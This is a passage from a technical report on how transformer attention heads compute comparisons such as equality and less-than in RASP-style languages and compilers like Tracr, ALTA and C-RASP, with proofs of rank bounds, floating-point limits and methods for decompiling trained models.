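*The Transformer Cookbook* notes that its lookup is exact only under hard attention, which gives all the weight to the highest score. Under softmax, the lookup is approximate, and the error depends on the gap between the highest score and the rest. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) shows that if the highest of $T$ scores leads by at least $\gamma$, the softmax weights differ from the hard attention weights by at most $2Te^{-\gamma}$ in total. With 1,000 positions, a gap of about 14.5 is enough to keep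 this total below 0.001. The quadratic score has a gap of 1, so it needs an inverse temperature of about 14.5 to guarantee this by the bound.

The bound is loose for lookups by position, where each value occurs once. Distant keys score so low that only the two neighbours matter, and at an inverse temperature of 10 the leak is about 0.009%, even for very long inputs. The leak can be much larger for lookups by token. If one token in 1,000 matches and the rest are off by one, about 4.3% of the weight goes to the wrong tokens at the same inverse temperature.

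Rounding is a more serious problem, since the gap stays at 1 while the scores grow with the square of the value. 32-bit floating point can represent every whole number up to 16,777,216 (4,096 squared). Beyond that, some neighbouring whole numbers round to the same value. For the query 4,100, the exact scores of the keys 4,099, 4,100 and 4,101 are 16,809,999, 16,810,000 and 16,809,999. In 32-bit arithmetic, all three round to 16,810,000, and a larger inverse temperature can't separate them.

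Using smaller numbers keeps the scores small but also shrinks the gap. *Transformers as Transducers* represents each position as a fraction of the input length $n$, which makes the score $(2qk-k^2)/n^2$ and the gap $1/n^2$. Its proof uses average-hard attention, which shares the weight equally among the highest-scoring positions, so any positive gap is enough. A softmax head would need an inverse temperature that grows with $n^2$. With Tracr's default of 100 and an input of 1,000 positions, a correct position in the middle of the input would get about 0.6% of the weight, and most of the rest would go to positions within about 100 steps of it.

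The same trade-off occurs with other compact encodings. In *Logical Languages Accepted by Transformer Encoders with Hard Attention* (2023), a head finds the *next* position, $i+1$. It assigns each position $i$ an angle of $\pi\cdot2^{-i}/10$ and records whether $i$ is odd or even. The score is the cosine of the difference between two angles, plus 10 if one position is odd and the other even, and minus 10 otherwise. Among the positions that get the bonus, $i+1$ has the closest angle, so it scores highest. The score has rank 3, because the cosine adds two to the rank and the odd-even term adds one. But $i+1$ scores only about $0.025\cdot4^{-i}$ higher than the next best position, $i+3$. At position 10, this gap is about $2\times10^{-8}$, which is far too small for 32-bit arithmetic to distinguish between scores of about 11.

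The construction in *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (2026), which is based on an irrational angle, has this limit. Multiples of such an angle never coincide on the circle, but they get closer together as the input grows. The proof covers inputs of any length under average-hard attention, but only inputs "up to a certain length" under softmax.

### Why less-than needs more dimensions

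Equality only requires one value to score highest. "Less than" also requires all the smaller values to score equally, because `aggregate` takes their plain average, so an exact version takes far more resources. The following proof was derived for this report, not taken from a published source.

Let $S$ be any matrix of scores for $m$ values, and suppose that for every query $q$ from 2 to $m$, the keys 1 to $q-1$ get exactly the same score and the key $q$ gets a lower one. The other scores can be anything. Now subtract from each column of $S$ the column to its right:

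$$D[q,k]=S[q,k]-S[q,k+1],\qquad k=1,\dots,m-1.$$

If $k+1$ is less than $q$, both keys are selected and the difference is 0. If $k+1$ equals $q$, key $k$ is selected and key $k+1$ is not, so the difference is positive. For queries 2 to $m$, $D$ is therefore a square triangular matrix, with zeros below the diagonal and positive numbers on it. Its determinant is the product of its diagonal entries, which is not zero, so $D$ has rank $m-1$. Every column of $D$ is a difference of two columns of $S$, and combining columns cannot raise the rank, so $S$ has rank at least $m-1$.

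For a check with $m=4$, take some arbitrary scores that meet the condition:

| | key 1 | key 2 | key 3 | key 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| query 2 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| query 3 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| query 4 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 4 |

The differences between neighbouring columns are

$$D=\begin{bmatrix}4&-2&3\\0&3&1\\0&0&3\end{bmatrix},$$

with determinant 4 · 3 · 3 = 36, so the rank is 3. Changing the scores of the unselected keys would only change entries on or above the diagonal, and those on it stay positive as long as the key equal to the query scores lower than the selected keys. Tracr's truth table has rank $m-1$, exactly the minimum, so no exact version could use fewer dimensions for the comparison itself.

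Geometry shows why the parabola does not help with "less than". With two key dimensions, each key is a point in a plane, each query is a direction, and the head selects the point or points furthest in that direction. Equality only needs each point to be the furthest in some direction, which is true of points on a parabola. For "less than" with four values, query 4 needs keys 1, 2 and 3 to tie, so they must lie on a line. Query 3 needs keys 1 and 2 to tie ahead of key 3. But keys 1 and 2 are different points, because query 2 selects only key 1, and if two different points on a line tie in some direction, the whole line ties. Query 3 would therefore also select key 3.

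### Less-than with unequal weights

The proof depends on the ties being exact. If the weights on the selected keys may differ somewhat, the rank can be much lower. The linear score $\beta(q-k)$ from the previous section, where $\beta$ is the inverse temperature, puts almost all the weight on the smallest key when $\beta$ is 100. Lowering $\beta$ doesn't fix this, because each step to the next larger key divides the weight by $e^\beta$, including the step from the selected keys to the unselected ones. For query 4, the weights on keys 1 to 4 should be 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 0. At $\beta=1$ they are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 makes them more equal but raises the weight on key 4 to 0.21.

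An exponential score does much better:

$$s(q,k)=-20\cdot1000^{\,k-q}.$$

This is the product of $-20\cdot1000^{-q}$ from the query and $1000^{k}$ from the key, so its rank is 1. For query 4, it gives

| | key 1 | key 2 | key 3 | key 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| score | −0.00000002 | −0.00002 | −0.02 | −20 |
| weight | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.329 | 0.0000000007 |

All keys below the query score almost 0, a key equal to it scores −20, and larger keys score −20,000 or less. A BOS token with a score of −10 would serve as the default, but would require one more dimension. Replacing 1,000 with a large enough number would make the selected weights as close to equal as desired.

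The exponential score is consistent with the proof because it only approximates "less than". Its differences are tiny, rather than zero, below the diagonal and enormous above it. Each row of $D$ is exactly a thousandth of the row above, so $D$ has rank 1. The lower bound of $m-1$ therefore applies to a compiler that must produce exact averages, but a trained head with an approximate "less than" need not have a high rank.

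Very large and very small numbers replace the extra dimensions. With a factor of 1,000 per step, only about 25 different values fit in the range of 32-bit floating-point numbers, whereas the quadratic score for equality works for about 4,000. Tracr's full table has no such limit, because all its entries are 0 or 1 before scaling.

### What the causal mask provides for free

Unlike other comparisons, a comparison between positions may already be built into a transformer. A causal mask removes every later position before the softmax, which is the same as applying the predicate "at most" to the positions. The mask needs no key dimensions, has no precision limit, and leaves the remaining positions' scores unchanged.

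The main running example of Lindner and colleagues, `frac_prevs`, computes what fraction of the tokens so far are an "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

On the input "xacx", `is_x` is [1, 0, 0, 1]. Each position averages these values over itself and everything before it:

| | x | a | c | x | `frac_prevs` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
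| position 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| position 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| position 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| position 3 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The compiled model has a 14-dimensional residual stream. Twelve dimensions hold the input, and the other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. An MLP writes `is_x`, and an attention head in the next layer computes the average. Every position selects at least itself, so no row is empty and the head never uses its default.

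Without a mask, the selector `prevs` requires a triangular truth table with a row and a column for every position. By the argument for "less than", the rank must be at least $m-1$ for the averages to be exact. With a mask, "always true" can replace `prevs`. The head gives every ordinary position the same score, the mask removes the later ones, and the softmax divides the weight equally among those that remain. The head needs only one dimension, to lower the score of the BOS token. Lindner and colleagues likewise note that the program no longer has to compute a mask itself when the model has one.

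Their program for checking parentheses calls `frac_prevs` once for opening and once for closing parentheses, then subtracts the second result from the first. On "a()b(c))", this gives 0, 1/2, 0, 0, 1/5, 1/6, 0 and −1/8. The last value is negative because there is one closing parenthesis too many. The two calls run in parallel as separate heads, so the compiled model has no more layers than the one for `frac_prevs`.

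The mask still lets each position attend to itself, so it does not provide *strictly* before. To average over the earlier positions alone, a head has to give them all the same score and its own position a lower one. This is the condition in the proof above, so an exact head still needs at least $m-1$ dimensions. Adding or removing the diagonal barely changes the rank of a truth table, but it determines whether the mask alone can do the comparison.

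For some other predicates, the mask reduces the required rank, but not to zero. If the score is $\beta k$, later positions score higher, and the latest position the mask allows is the current one. So a masked head can select its own position with rank 1, while an unmasked head needs rank 2.

Programs that need to look ahead don't work under a causal mask. The usual program for input length counts the positions that an "always true" selector picks. With a mask, it would return 1, 2 and 3 on "abc", instead of 3 at every position. DeepMind's library lists `length`, string reversal and sorting as working only in unmasked models, and `frac_prevs` and `shift_by` as working with or without a mask.

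### Sorting with less-than and equality

The sorting program from the previous section, which Lindner and colleagues call `sort_unique`, combines the two comparisons. The head that counts smaller tokens uses "less than", and the head that moves tokens to their places uses "equal to". On 3 1 2, their selectors are

$$\underbrace{\begin{bmatrix}0&1&1\\0&0&0\\0&1&0\end{bmatrix}}_{\text{key token}\;<\;\text{query token}}\qquad
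\underbrace{\begin{bmatrix}0&1&0\\0&0&1\\1&0&0\end{bmatrix}}_{\text{key's target}\;=\;\text{query's position}}$$

In both matrices, the columns stand for the tokens 3, 1 and 2 in their original order. The row sums of the left matrix are the target positions 2, 0 and 1. The right matrix has exactly one 1 in every row and column, so it rearranges the tokens without losing or duplicating any.

The paper's listing of this program mistakenly uses `<=`, but DeepMind's library uses the strict comparison. The library's example sorts 2 4 3 1, and the number of strictly smaller values for each entry is 1, 3, 2 and 0.

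The paper's listing for inputs with duplicates has another discrepancy. It computes the adjusted keys as `(keys + indices + min_key) / context_length`. For the input 2 1 2, with a minimum key of 1 and a maximum length of 3, this gives 1, 1 and 5/3, so the first 2 ties with the 1. The library instead adds `min_key * i / max_seq_len` to the key at position $i$, which gives 2, 4/3 and 8/3 and keeps the right order. This works for whole numbers if `min_key` is 1, but a larger value could move a small key past the next one. With a `min_key` of 5 and a maximum length of 2, for example, the keys 6 and 5 become 6 and 7.5, so the program leaves them in the wrong order.

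The second head could be compressed further than the counting head. When the input has no duplicates, every position has exactly one matching target, so the quadratic score could replace the identity matrix in the second head and reduce its comparison to two dimensions. The counting head needs ties because it computes the count from how evenly the attention is divided. An exact version of it needs at least n − 1 dimensions for n token values.

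Even there, an approximate comparison could be good enough, because counts are whole numbers. With the exponential score and a BOS score of 0, the counts for 3 1 2 would be about 1.98, 0.00 and 0.98. An MLP that rounds each result to the nearest whole number would still return 2, 0 and 1. The error would not build up with larger counts, as long as the tokens are distinct whole numbers. Only a key one below the query has a noticeably reduced weight, so the count would be at most about 0.02 too low.

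## Combined predicates and the limits of a single head

RASP lets a programmer join selectors with `and`, `or` and `not`. For example, the selector for "the same token at an earlier position" is

```
same_earlier = select(tokens, tokens, ==) and select(indices, indices, <)
```

Tracr accepts such combinations only when both selectors use the same key and query variables. It can then merge the two predicates into one truth table. For example, joining "less than" and "equal to" with "or" gives "at most". In `same_earlier`, one selector compares tokens and the other compares positions, so a truth table over only tokens or only positions can't represent the combination. In an appendix, Lindner and colleagues determine which of these mixed combinations a single attention head could still compute.

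### Adding and subtracting score matrices

For `not`, the compiler can swap the 0s and 1s in the truth table, or flip the sign of the whole matrix. With the sign flipped, pairs that fail the original test score 0 and pairs that meet it score −1, so the softmax gives more weight to the pairs that fail. A BOS strength of −1/2 puts the BOS token's score between the two.

For `and`, the compiler can add the two matrices. A pair then scores 2 if it meets both tests, 1 if it meets one and 0 if it meets neither. The BOS strength has to rise to 3/2, so that only pairs meeting both tests beat the BOS token. (For counting, where the BOS token must tie with the selected keys, the strength is 2.) On the input 2 1 2, the scores for `same_earlier` at the default inverse temperature of 100 are

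| | BOS | key 2 | key 1 | key 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| query 2 | 150 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| query 1 | 150 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| query 2 | 150 | 200 | 100 | 100 |

Only the last token has an equal token before it, and only its row contains a 200. The other two queries attend to the BOS token. With the usual BOS strength of 1/2, the BOS token would score 50, and those queries would instead attend to keys that pass only one of the tests.

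For any number $k$ of tests, a BOS strength of $k-\tfrac12$ separates the keys that meet all of them from the rest. The method also needs few key dimensions, because the ranks of the matrices add up. For 10 tokens and 10 positions, "equal to" has rank 10, "less than" has rank 9 and the BOS term adds 1, so `same_earlier` fits into 20 key dimensions.

An earlier draft of the Tracr paper claimed that a single head could not do this. In an online discussion, a LessWrong user called Gurkenglas objected that the draft's argument required scores of exactly 0 and 1 and so left out the softmax. Scores of 0, 1,000 and 2,000 produce only two different weights if a dummy token also scores 2,000. One of the paper's authors agreed but said that such a token would clash with Tracr's default outputs, which rely on a BOS strength of 1/2. The strength of 3/2 in the published appendix removes this conflict.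 Lindner and colleagues thank Gurkenglas for pointing out the mistake.

### Why "or" fails

Combining `not` and `and` does not produce `or` here, although in logic those two can build every other combination. "A or B" is the opposite of "neither A nor B". Subtracting both matrices gives "neither A nor B", with scores of 0 for pairs that meet neither test and −1 or −2 for the others. Flipping the sign again brings back the sum of the two matrices, which is the matrix for `and`.

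| | meets both | meets one | meets neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| sum of the matrices | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| scores that `or` needs | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose one key meets both tests, another meets one and a third meets neither. An `or` should give them weights of 1/2, 1/2 and 0. At an inverse temperature of 100, the key that meets both tests gets almost all the weight. At 1, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. No value in between works, because the keys' scores of 2, 1 and 0 are evenly spaced. Reducing the third key's weight relative to the second's therefore reduces the second's relative to the first's by the same factor.

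A cleverer matrix would not help either. If the two tests read different variables at the key position, the score for a given query is the sum of one contribution from each variable. The four kinds of key therefore satisfy

$$s(\text{both})+s(\text{neither})=s(\text{only A})+s(\text{only B}).$$

For `or`, keys that meet both tests, keys that meet only A and keys that meet only B must all have the same score. The equation then forces keys that meet neither test to have that score too. For `and`, keys can score 2 if they meet both tests, 1 if they meet only one and 0 if they meet neither. These scores satisfy the equation, since 2 + 0 = 1 + 1.

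Overlap between the tests causes the trouble. Equality is itself an `or`, because two tokens are equal if both are 1, or both are 2, or both are 3. The table for each of these tests has a single 1, and adding the tables gives the identity matrix. Adding them works here because no pair of tokens can meet two tests at once.

### Lemma F.1

Lindner and colleagues prove a more general result, Lemma F.1, for two selectors A and B. It rests on four premises:

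1. The query variable and key variable of A, and those of B, occupy four separate, orthogonal subspaces of the residual stream.
2. One matrix computes all the scores and reads only these four variables. It may also pair the query variable of one selector with the key variable of the other.
3. With some BOS strength, the attention weights approach those of "A or B" as the inverse temperature grows, so all selected keys share the attention equally.
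4. Any value of one variable can occur together with any values of the others. The paper brings this up only after the proof.

By the lemma, either one of the predicates always gives the same answer, or both have rank 1. A rank-1 predicate consists of a test on the query alone and a test on the key alone, such as "the query is a vowel and the key is a consonant".

For the proof, suppose that B accepts some pairs and rejects others. Take a query and a key whose B values make B say yes. The `or` selects this key whatever its A value is, so changing that value from $k$ to $k'$ must leave the score unchanged. If $q_A$ and $q_B$ are the query's two values, this means

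$$\big[s(q_A,k')-s(q_A,k)\big]+\big[s(q_B,k')-s(q_B,k)\big]=0.$$

The second bracket does not contain $q_A$, so the first bracket must be the same number for every $q_A$.

When the B values make B false, the `or` selects exactly the keys that A selects. Changing a key's A value from $k$ to $k'$ still changes the score by the same amount for every $q_A$, so every $q_A$ ranks the keys in the same order. The selected keys are always those at the top of the ranking, so any two query values that select something select the same keys. Every row of A's truth table is therefore either all zeros or a copy of one fixed row, and the table has rank 1 (or 0, if A is never true). The same holds for B, by exchanging A and B.

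The published proof sets the first bracket to zero, but this does not follow because the second bracket may be nonzero. The weaker statement used here is enough for the rest of the argument.

The lemma rules out `or` for two equality tests, and for two "less than" tests on three or more values. Lindner and colleagues leave open whether `or` is possible for rank-1 predicates. The equation for the four kinds of key settles most of these cases. For example, "the key's token is a vowel, or the key's position is even" combines two rank-1 tests, but a single head cannot compute it because all four kinds of key can occur. Under these premises, an `or` can work only if at least one of the tests ignores the key.

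### Sorting with duplicates

The sorting program of Weiss and colleagues needs an `or`. To find a token's place in the sorted output, it counts the smaller tokens and also the equal tokens at earlier positions:

```
before = select(tokens, tokens, <) or
         (select(tokens, tokens, ==) and select(indices, indices, <))
```

On 2 1 2, the two halves and their combination are

$$\underbrace{\begin{bmatrix}0&1&0\\0&0&0\\0&1&0\end{bmatrix}}_{\text{smaller}}\;\text{or}\;\underbrace{\begin{bmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0&0\\1&0&0\end{bmatrix}}_{\text{equal and earlier}}=\begin{bmatrix}0&1&0\\0&0&0\\1&1&0\end{bmatrix}.$$

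The row sums are 1, 0 and 2, so the two 2s get different places.

Lemma F.1 does not cover this selector because both halves use the tokens, which violates its first premise. Lindner and colleagues mention that shared variables might offer a way around the lemma, but they do not pursue the idea. The halves also never overlap, since no token is both smaller than another and equal to it.

A single head still fails if it reads tokens and positions from separate dimensions, and two inputs are enough to show this. In 1 2 1, the middle token has to select both 1s, so they must have the same score. A token's contribution to the score does not depend on its position, so replacing both 1s with 2s changes their scores by the same amount. The first and last tokens of 2 2 2 therefore also tie, but the middle token has to select the first 2 and not the last.

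One way round this is to store each pair of values as a single value. For a selector that requires `A == B` and `C == D`, where A and C are key variables and B and D are query variables, an MLP first computes the pairs (A, C) and (B, D). A single truth table can then hold the answer for every combination of key pair and query pair. This method works for any combination of selectors, including `or`. (The listing in the Tracr paper pairs A with B and C with D by mistake, so it compares A with C.)

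This approach needs one dimension for every pair of values. With 10 token values and 10 positions, the pairs need 100 dimensions on top of the 20 already in the stream, and the truth table has 10,000 entries. If the pairs are in dictionary order, `before` is "less than", so its table has rank 99. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 1,000 positions, the pairs would need 50 million dimensions. Lindner and colleagues decided not to build this into Tracr because it needs so many dimensions and because the extra MLPs would break the one-to-one match between selectors and attention heads.

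Adding a small multiple of the index to each key, as their own sorting program does, also avoids the `or`, but it saves no space. With keys from 1 to 10, ten positions and a multiple of 0.1, the adjusted keys run from 1.0 to 10.9 and take 100 different values, as many as there are key-position pairs. The method is also less general than the product space, and works here because position only breaks ties between equal tokens.

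Since the program only needs a count, a transformer could also use two heads. One counts the smaller tokens, and the other counts the equal and earlier ones by adding two matrices, as for `same_earlier`. On 2 1 2, they return 1, 0, 1 and 0, 0, 1, which add up to the correct positions 1, 0, 2. If two selectors overlap, a third head can count the keys that meet both tests, and an MLP can subtract that count from the sum. Tracr does not support the two-head version either, because it would have to compile the `and`.

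### Comparison in ALTA and B-RASP

*ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) presents another language and compiler for transformers, which unlike Tracr supports loops. A head selects the keys whose value equals the query's value or, if the query variable holds a set, belongs to that set. The programmer cannot supply a different predicate.

This restricts ALTA less than it seems to, because an MLP can compute the set beforehand. For "less than", the MLP gives a query with the token 3 the set {1, 2}, which ALTA stores as the vector [1, 1, 0], the row for query 3 in Tracr's truth table. ALTA moves the table from the query-key matrix to the MLP. Shaw and colleagues note that sets can produce any selector.

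ALTA also lets a head restrict which relative positions it attends to, and applies this restriction after the selection, so it provides one kind of `and` directly. For `same_earlier`, a head tests tokens for equality and keeps only the matches at earlier positions. The sorting selector would still need pairs or a second head, since it has to include smaller tokens both before and after the current position.

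B-RASP, a Boolean version of RASP, describes transformers with masked hard attention, in which each position reads from the single earlier position with the highest score instead of averaging over several. If positions tie, it reads from the latest. *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models* (Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner, 2025) bases a transformer on a B-RASP program for STRIPS, a planning formalism in which actions have preconditions and make facts true or false. The transformer uses one head for each fact. The score for two actions is 1 if the later action requires the fact and the earlier one changes it, and 0 otherwise. This score is a rank-1 predicate. Because ties go to the latest position, the head finds the latest action that changed the fact and reads whether that action made it false.

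With hard attention, only one position wins, so the selected positions don't have to share the attention equally. The sum of two matrices would still not act as an `or`, since a key with a score of 2 would beat a later key with a score of 1. Hard attention would also lose the ability to count. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compares seven theories of what transformers can do. Those that assume hard attention predict that transformers cannot tell which of two symbols is in the majority, but small transformers learned this task, even for inputs eight times as long as those in training.

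### Counting without comparing

C-RASP, or Counting RASP, keeps the counting and gives up the comparison. Information moves between positions only through prefix counts,

$$C(i)=\#[\,j\le i: P(j)\,],$$

where $P$ is a test on position $j$ alone. A program may combine tests with `and`, `or` and `not` as it likes, because each combination concerns a single position and needs no attention. The corresponding head has query and key matrices of zero, so it attends equally to everything so far.

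A C-RASP program can still find how often the current letter has occurred by counting every letter and then choosing the right count. This takes 26 counts for a 26-letter alphabet, whereas RASP needs one equality selector. Altabaa and colleagues prove that this kind of increase is unavoidable for retrieval. In their task, the input lists $2^m$ items, each with an $m$-bit key and a one-bit value, followed by a query key. The model must return the value stored under that key.

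| | size needed for $2^m$ items |
|---|---|
| one softmax head | width $m+2$ |
| C-RASP program | at least on the order of $2^m/m$ counts |

The lower bound holds because the query comes last and cannot influence the earlier counts. Those counts must therefore preserve all $2^m$ stored bits, but each count is a number up to about $2^m$, which holds only about $m$ bits. For a million items ($m=20$), the task takes either one head of width 22 or, up to a constant factor, tens of thousands of counts.

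The head can be so small because equality of two $m$-bit keys is an `and` of $m$ equality tests, one for each bit. If each bit is +1 or −1, the dot product of query and key adds up these tests. The dot product is $m$ for a match and at least 2 lower for any other key. With 16 dimensions, the head can separate 65,536 values, more than GPT-2's vocabulary, using scores between −16 and 16. Unlike the quadratic score from the previous section, this score doesn't run into rounding problems as the number of values grows.

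Earlier work had proved that C-RASP and fixed-precision transformers can recognise the same languages. The proof uses a separate count for every possible query vector, so we can infer little from the equivalence about models of realistic size. Altabaa and colleagues also found the gap when they trained softmax and uniform-attention transformers on retrieval tasks. Yet of the seven theories, C-RASP matched their results on longer inputs most often, in 13 of 16 cases. One mismatch was a task that depends on comparison, in which the model must find the previous occurrence of the current token and return the token after it. C-RASP cannot express this task, but some of the small transformers learned it and still solved it at eight times the training length.

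### Adding a match predicate

Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, put a comparison back into C-RASP. They study whether a transformer can check plans that mention more objects than it saw in training. A separate count for every object is impossible if the number of objects has no limit. Their extension, C*-RASP, therefore allows a program to count the positions $j$ that satisfy a match predicate,

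$$\chi(i,j)=\bigwedge_{k=1}^{K}\left(c_{j-\delta_k}=c_{i-\gamma_k}+\tau_k\right).$$

Here $c_i$ is the object name at position $i$, and $\delta_k$, $\gamma_k$ and $\tau_k$ are fixed whole numbers. Suppose a plan contains the action `pick(b, r, g)`, in which a robot picks up ball b in room r with gripper g. The program has to find the fact `at(b, r)` in the description of the initial state. Two equality tests, one for the ball and one for the room, are enough for any names.

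The match predicate can only test equality, up to a fixed shift, and can only combine tests with `and`. These are the comparisons a single head can compute by adding matrices, once earlier layers have copied the neighbouring names to positions $i$ and $j$. A program doesn't need `or` inside the predicate because C*-RASP can add and subtract counts, as in the version of sorting with several heads.

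C*-RASP still cannot, in general, find the *latest* match, which is the one thing B-RASP's heads do. Suppose a plan adds red balls to a bag twice and then removes all of them. Comparing the two additions with the one removal would wrongly imply that the bag still contains red balls. If the rules forbid adding a colour that is already there, additions and removals alternate and the counts give the right answer. Sarrof and colleagues trained transformers on plans of up to 100 actions and tested them on plans of up to 200. Accuracy stayed high under the stricter rules but fell as plans got longer when the rules allowed redundant actions.

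Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, avoid this limit by having each intermediate reasoning step record a change to a variable, along with its old and new values. The current value is the one the variable has changed to more often than it has changed away from, allowing for its starting value, so the model can find it by matching and counting. In their experiments, transformers using this format to determine whether a string has an even number of 1s still succeeded at twice the training length, while those using an ordinary reasoning format failed.

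## Comparisons learned by small transformers trained on algorithmic tasks

A compiled head carries out the comparison the programmer wrote. Training only rewards correct outputs, so a trained transformer may solve the same task with a different comparison, or with none. To look for such differences, Weiss and colleagues trained transformers on eight tasks for which they had written programs, giving each model as many layers and heads as its program required. The best of four runs reached at least 99.5% accuracy on seven tasks and 96% on the eighth, which was to list the letters of the input by frequency.

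The learned attention rarely looks like the program's selectors. The closest match is in the model trained to count how often each letter occurs in an input with a BOS token. Its head attends to every copy of the current letter and to the BOS token, as Tracr's counting head does. In the model trained to reverse strings, the second layer attends to the opposite position, as in the program. But the first layer attends more to the last position, while the program averages over the whole input to find the length.

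Trained models differ most from the RASP program on sorting. The program needs two layers, yet models with one layer averaged 99.0% accuracy, and 99.9% with two heads and a wider residual stream. Their attention was close to uniform. Weiss and colleagues suggest that the models learned a bucket sort, which counts how often each letter of a fixed alphabet occurs and uses the counts to work out the sorted order. On "§caba", where § is the BOS token, uniform attention gives "a" a total weight of 2/5 and "b", "c" and § a weight of 1/5 each. Dividing by the weight of § gives counts of 2, 1 and 1, so the sorted string is "aabc", and an MLP at the third letter's position can output "b". With this method, no head needs to compare two tokens, but the alphabet must be fixed (100 tokens in this experiment), while the RASP program works for any alphabet.

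Weiss and colleagues also tested whether gradient descent could produce the program's attention patterns when models were trained to match them. They trained three more models, for sorting, listing letters by frequency and computing a "double histogram" (counting how many different letters occur as often as the current one). The training loss penalized any difference between a head's attention weights and the program's selector. All three models reached at least 99% accuracy, and their attention heatmaps were similar to the selectors.

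The selector for sorting combines "smaller" with "equal and earlier". The previous section showed that a single head cannot compute this combination exactly if tokens and positions contribute separately to the score. The published heatmap does not show whether the trained model computes the "equal and earlier" part, because no letter occurs twice in its input, "§fedcbaABCDEF".

### Recovering a table from a trained head

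Comparing heatmaps by eye shows what a head does on only a few inputs. A compiled head's weights directly contain its truth table, but in a trained model each token has an embedding, a vector spread over many dimensions, so the entries of $W_{QK}$ mean little on their own. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* recovers a table by multiplying the embeddings into the matrix.

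At the input of a GPT-2-style model, the vector at position $i$ is the sum of a token embedding $E[t_i]$ and a position embedding $P[i]$. The score for query position $i$ and key position $j$ therefore splits into four terms:

$$s(i,j)=E[t_i]\,W_{QK}\,E[t_j]^T+E[t_i]\,W_{QK}\,P[j]^T+P[i]\,W_{QK}\,E[t_j]^T+P[i]\,W_{QK}\,P[j]^T.$$

The matrix $E\,W_{QK}E^T$ has a row for each query token and a column for each key token. It is the learned counterpart of Tracr's truth-table matrix, except that its entries can be any real numbers. The last term gives a similar table for pairs of positions, and the middle two terms relate tokens to positions.

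D-RASP (Decompiled RASP) is a dialect built around such tables. Its `select` takes a matrix of scores instead of the predicate used in RASP, and its `aggregate` adds up one or more selectors and applies the softmax. A selector can also use a vector of scores that depends only on the key. Any GPT-2-style model with linear layer normalisation can be translated exactly into D-RASP.

Layer normalisation subtracts a vector's mean and divides the result by the vector's standard deviation. Because this divisor depends on the whole vector and changes from one position to the next, the score generally no longer splits into separate terms. The researchers replace the divisor with a trained constant and check whether the model still behaves the same. If it doesn't, the decompilation fails.

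The translated program needs a separate variable for every path that information can take through the model, so its length grows exponentially with the number of layers. On the task of finding the most frequent letter in a string, a model with one layer of four heads translates into 56 lines, while a model with four layers of four heads translates into 16,201,616.

Pruning makes these programs readable. The researchers give each connection a gate and train the gates to close as many as possible while keeping the output probabilities near those of the original model. Closing a gate replaces the information on that connection with a constant. To avoid writing out millions of lines, they prune whole components before splitting what remains into paths. Both programs for finding the most frequent letter shrink to the same three lines, in which one head attends uniformly and the output equals the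 resulting letter frequencies.

Match accuracy is the share of inputs on which the program makes the same prediction as the original model at every position that counted in training. A decompilation succeeds if its match accuracy is at least 90%. A successful program can therefore differ from the model on up to a tenth of inputs, but even one differing token in a long answer counts as a mismatch.

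### The library of simple matrices

After pruning, the researchers try to replace each remaining table with one from a small library:

| library matrix | pattern | depends on the query |
|---|---|---|
| zeros | all keys score the same | no |
| special token | a column of 1s for BOS, SEP or EOS | no |
| ramp | scores rise or fall steadily along the keys | no |
| diagonal | identity | yes |
| shifted diagonal | identity moved by one or two places | yes |
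| every $k$th | 1 where both values are multiples of $k$ | yes |

The SEP token marks the end of the input, and EOS marks the end of the answer. Special tokens often behave differently from ordinary ones, so their rows can use a different library matrix. The researchers try the matrices in a fixed order, starting with zeros, and accept the first that keeps at least 95% of the pruned program's match accuracy. They multiply every library matrix by 10,000, which makes attention practically all-or-nothing.

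A replacement thus shows only that the simple matrix is good enough for the task, and the learned matrix may have different entries. The library also has no triangular matrix, so it could not identify "less than" even in a head that computed it perfectly. Where no library matrix fits, the researchers train the table's entries towards small whole numbers and inspect the result by eye. Library matrices replaced 34% of the `select` operations in the published programs.

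### Which models the method can decompile

The researchers trained small models on 11 algorithmic tasks and 17 formal languages (sets of strings defined by a rule, such as balanced parentheses up to a fixed depth). Training inputs had at most 50 tokens and test inputs up to 150. For each task, they kept the model that did best on the longer inputs.

| | generalised to longer inputs | decompiled | did not generalise | decompiled |
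|---|---|---|---|---|
| algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The three failures among the algorithmic tasks were parity, binary addition and copying strings with many repeated symbols. In the five languages where a model generalised but the method failed, the model depended on the original, nonlinear layer normalisation.

These results support the conjecture that transformers generalise to longer inputs when they implement a short RASP program. They are less clear-cut than they appear in the table, because each entry reports the outcome for a task rather than for a typical training run. When the researchers trained ten models per algorithmic task from different random seeds, only one of the ten models for counting upwards generalised. Generalising and decompiling were also less closely linked in these runs. All ten models generalised on one of the copying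 tasks, but the method decompiled only seven of them. On a task with three interleaved majority votes, it decompiled two models although none of the ten generalised.

Some failures may also come from the test itself. A model that does poorly on long inputs can make erratic errors, which a short program would have to reproduce. The researchers therefore took six models that were nearly perfect on training lengths but poor on long inputs, and required a match only on inputs of at most 50 tokens. They could then simplify three of the models, but the other three still needed their original layer normalisation. So at least some models solve a task on training lengths by a mechanism that the method cannot express.

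### Copying with "one before" and "equal to"

The result closest to compiled form comes from copying a string in which no token occurs twice. A model with two layers of one head each becomes a program with two comparisons, both from the library. In the notation used so far, leaving out the special tokens, it is

```
prev = aggregate(select(indices, indices - 1, ==), tokens)
next = aggregate(select(prev, tokens, ==), tokens)
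```

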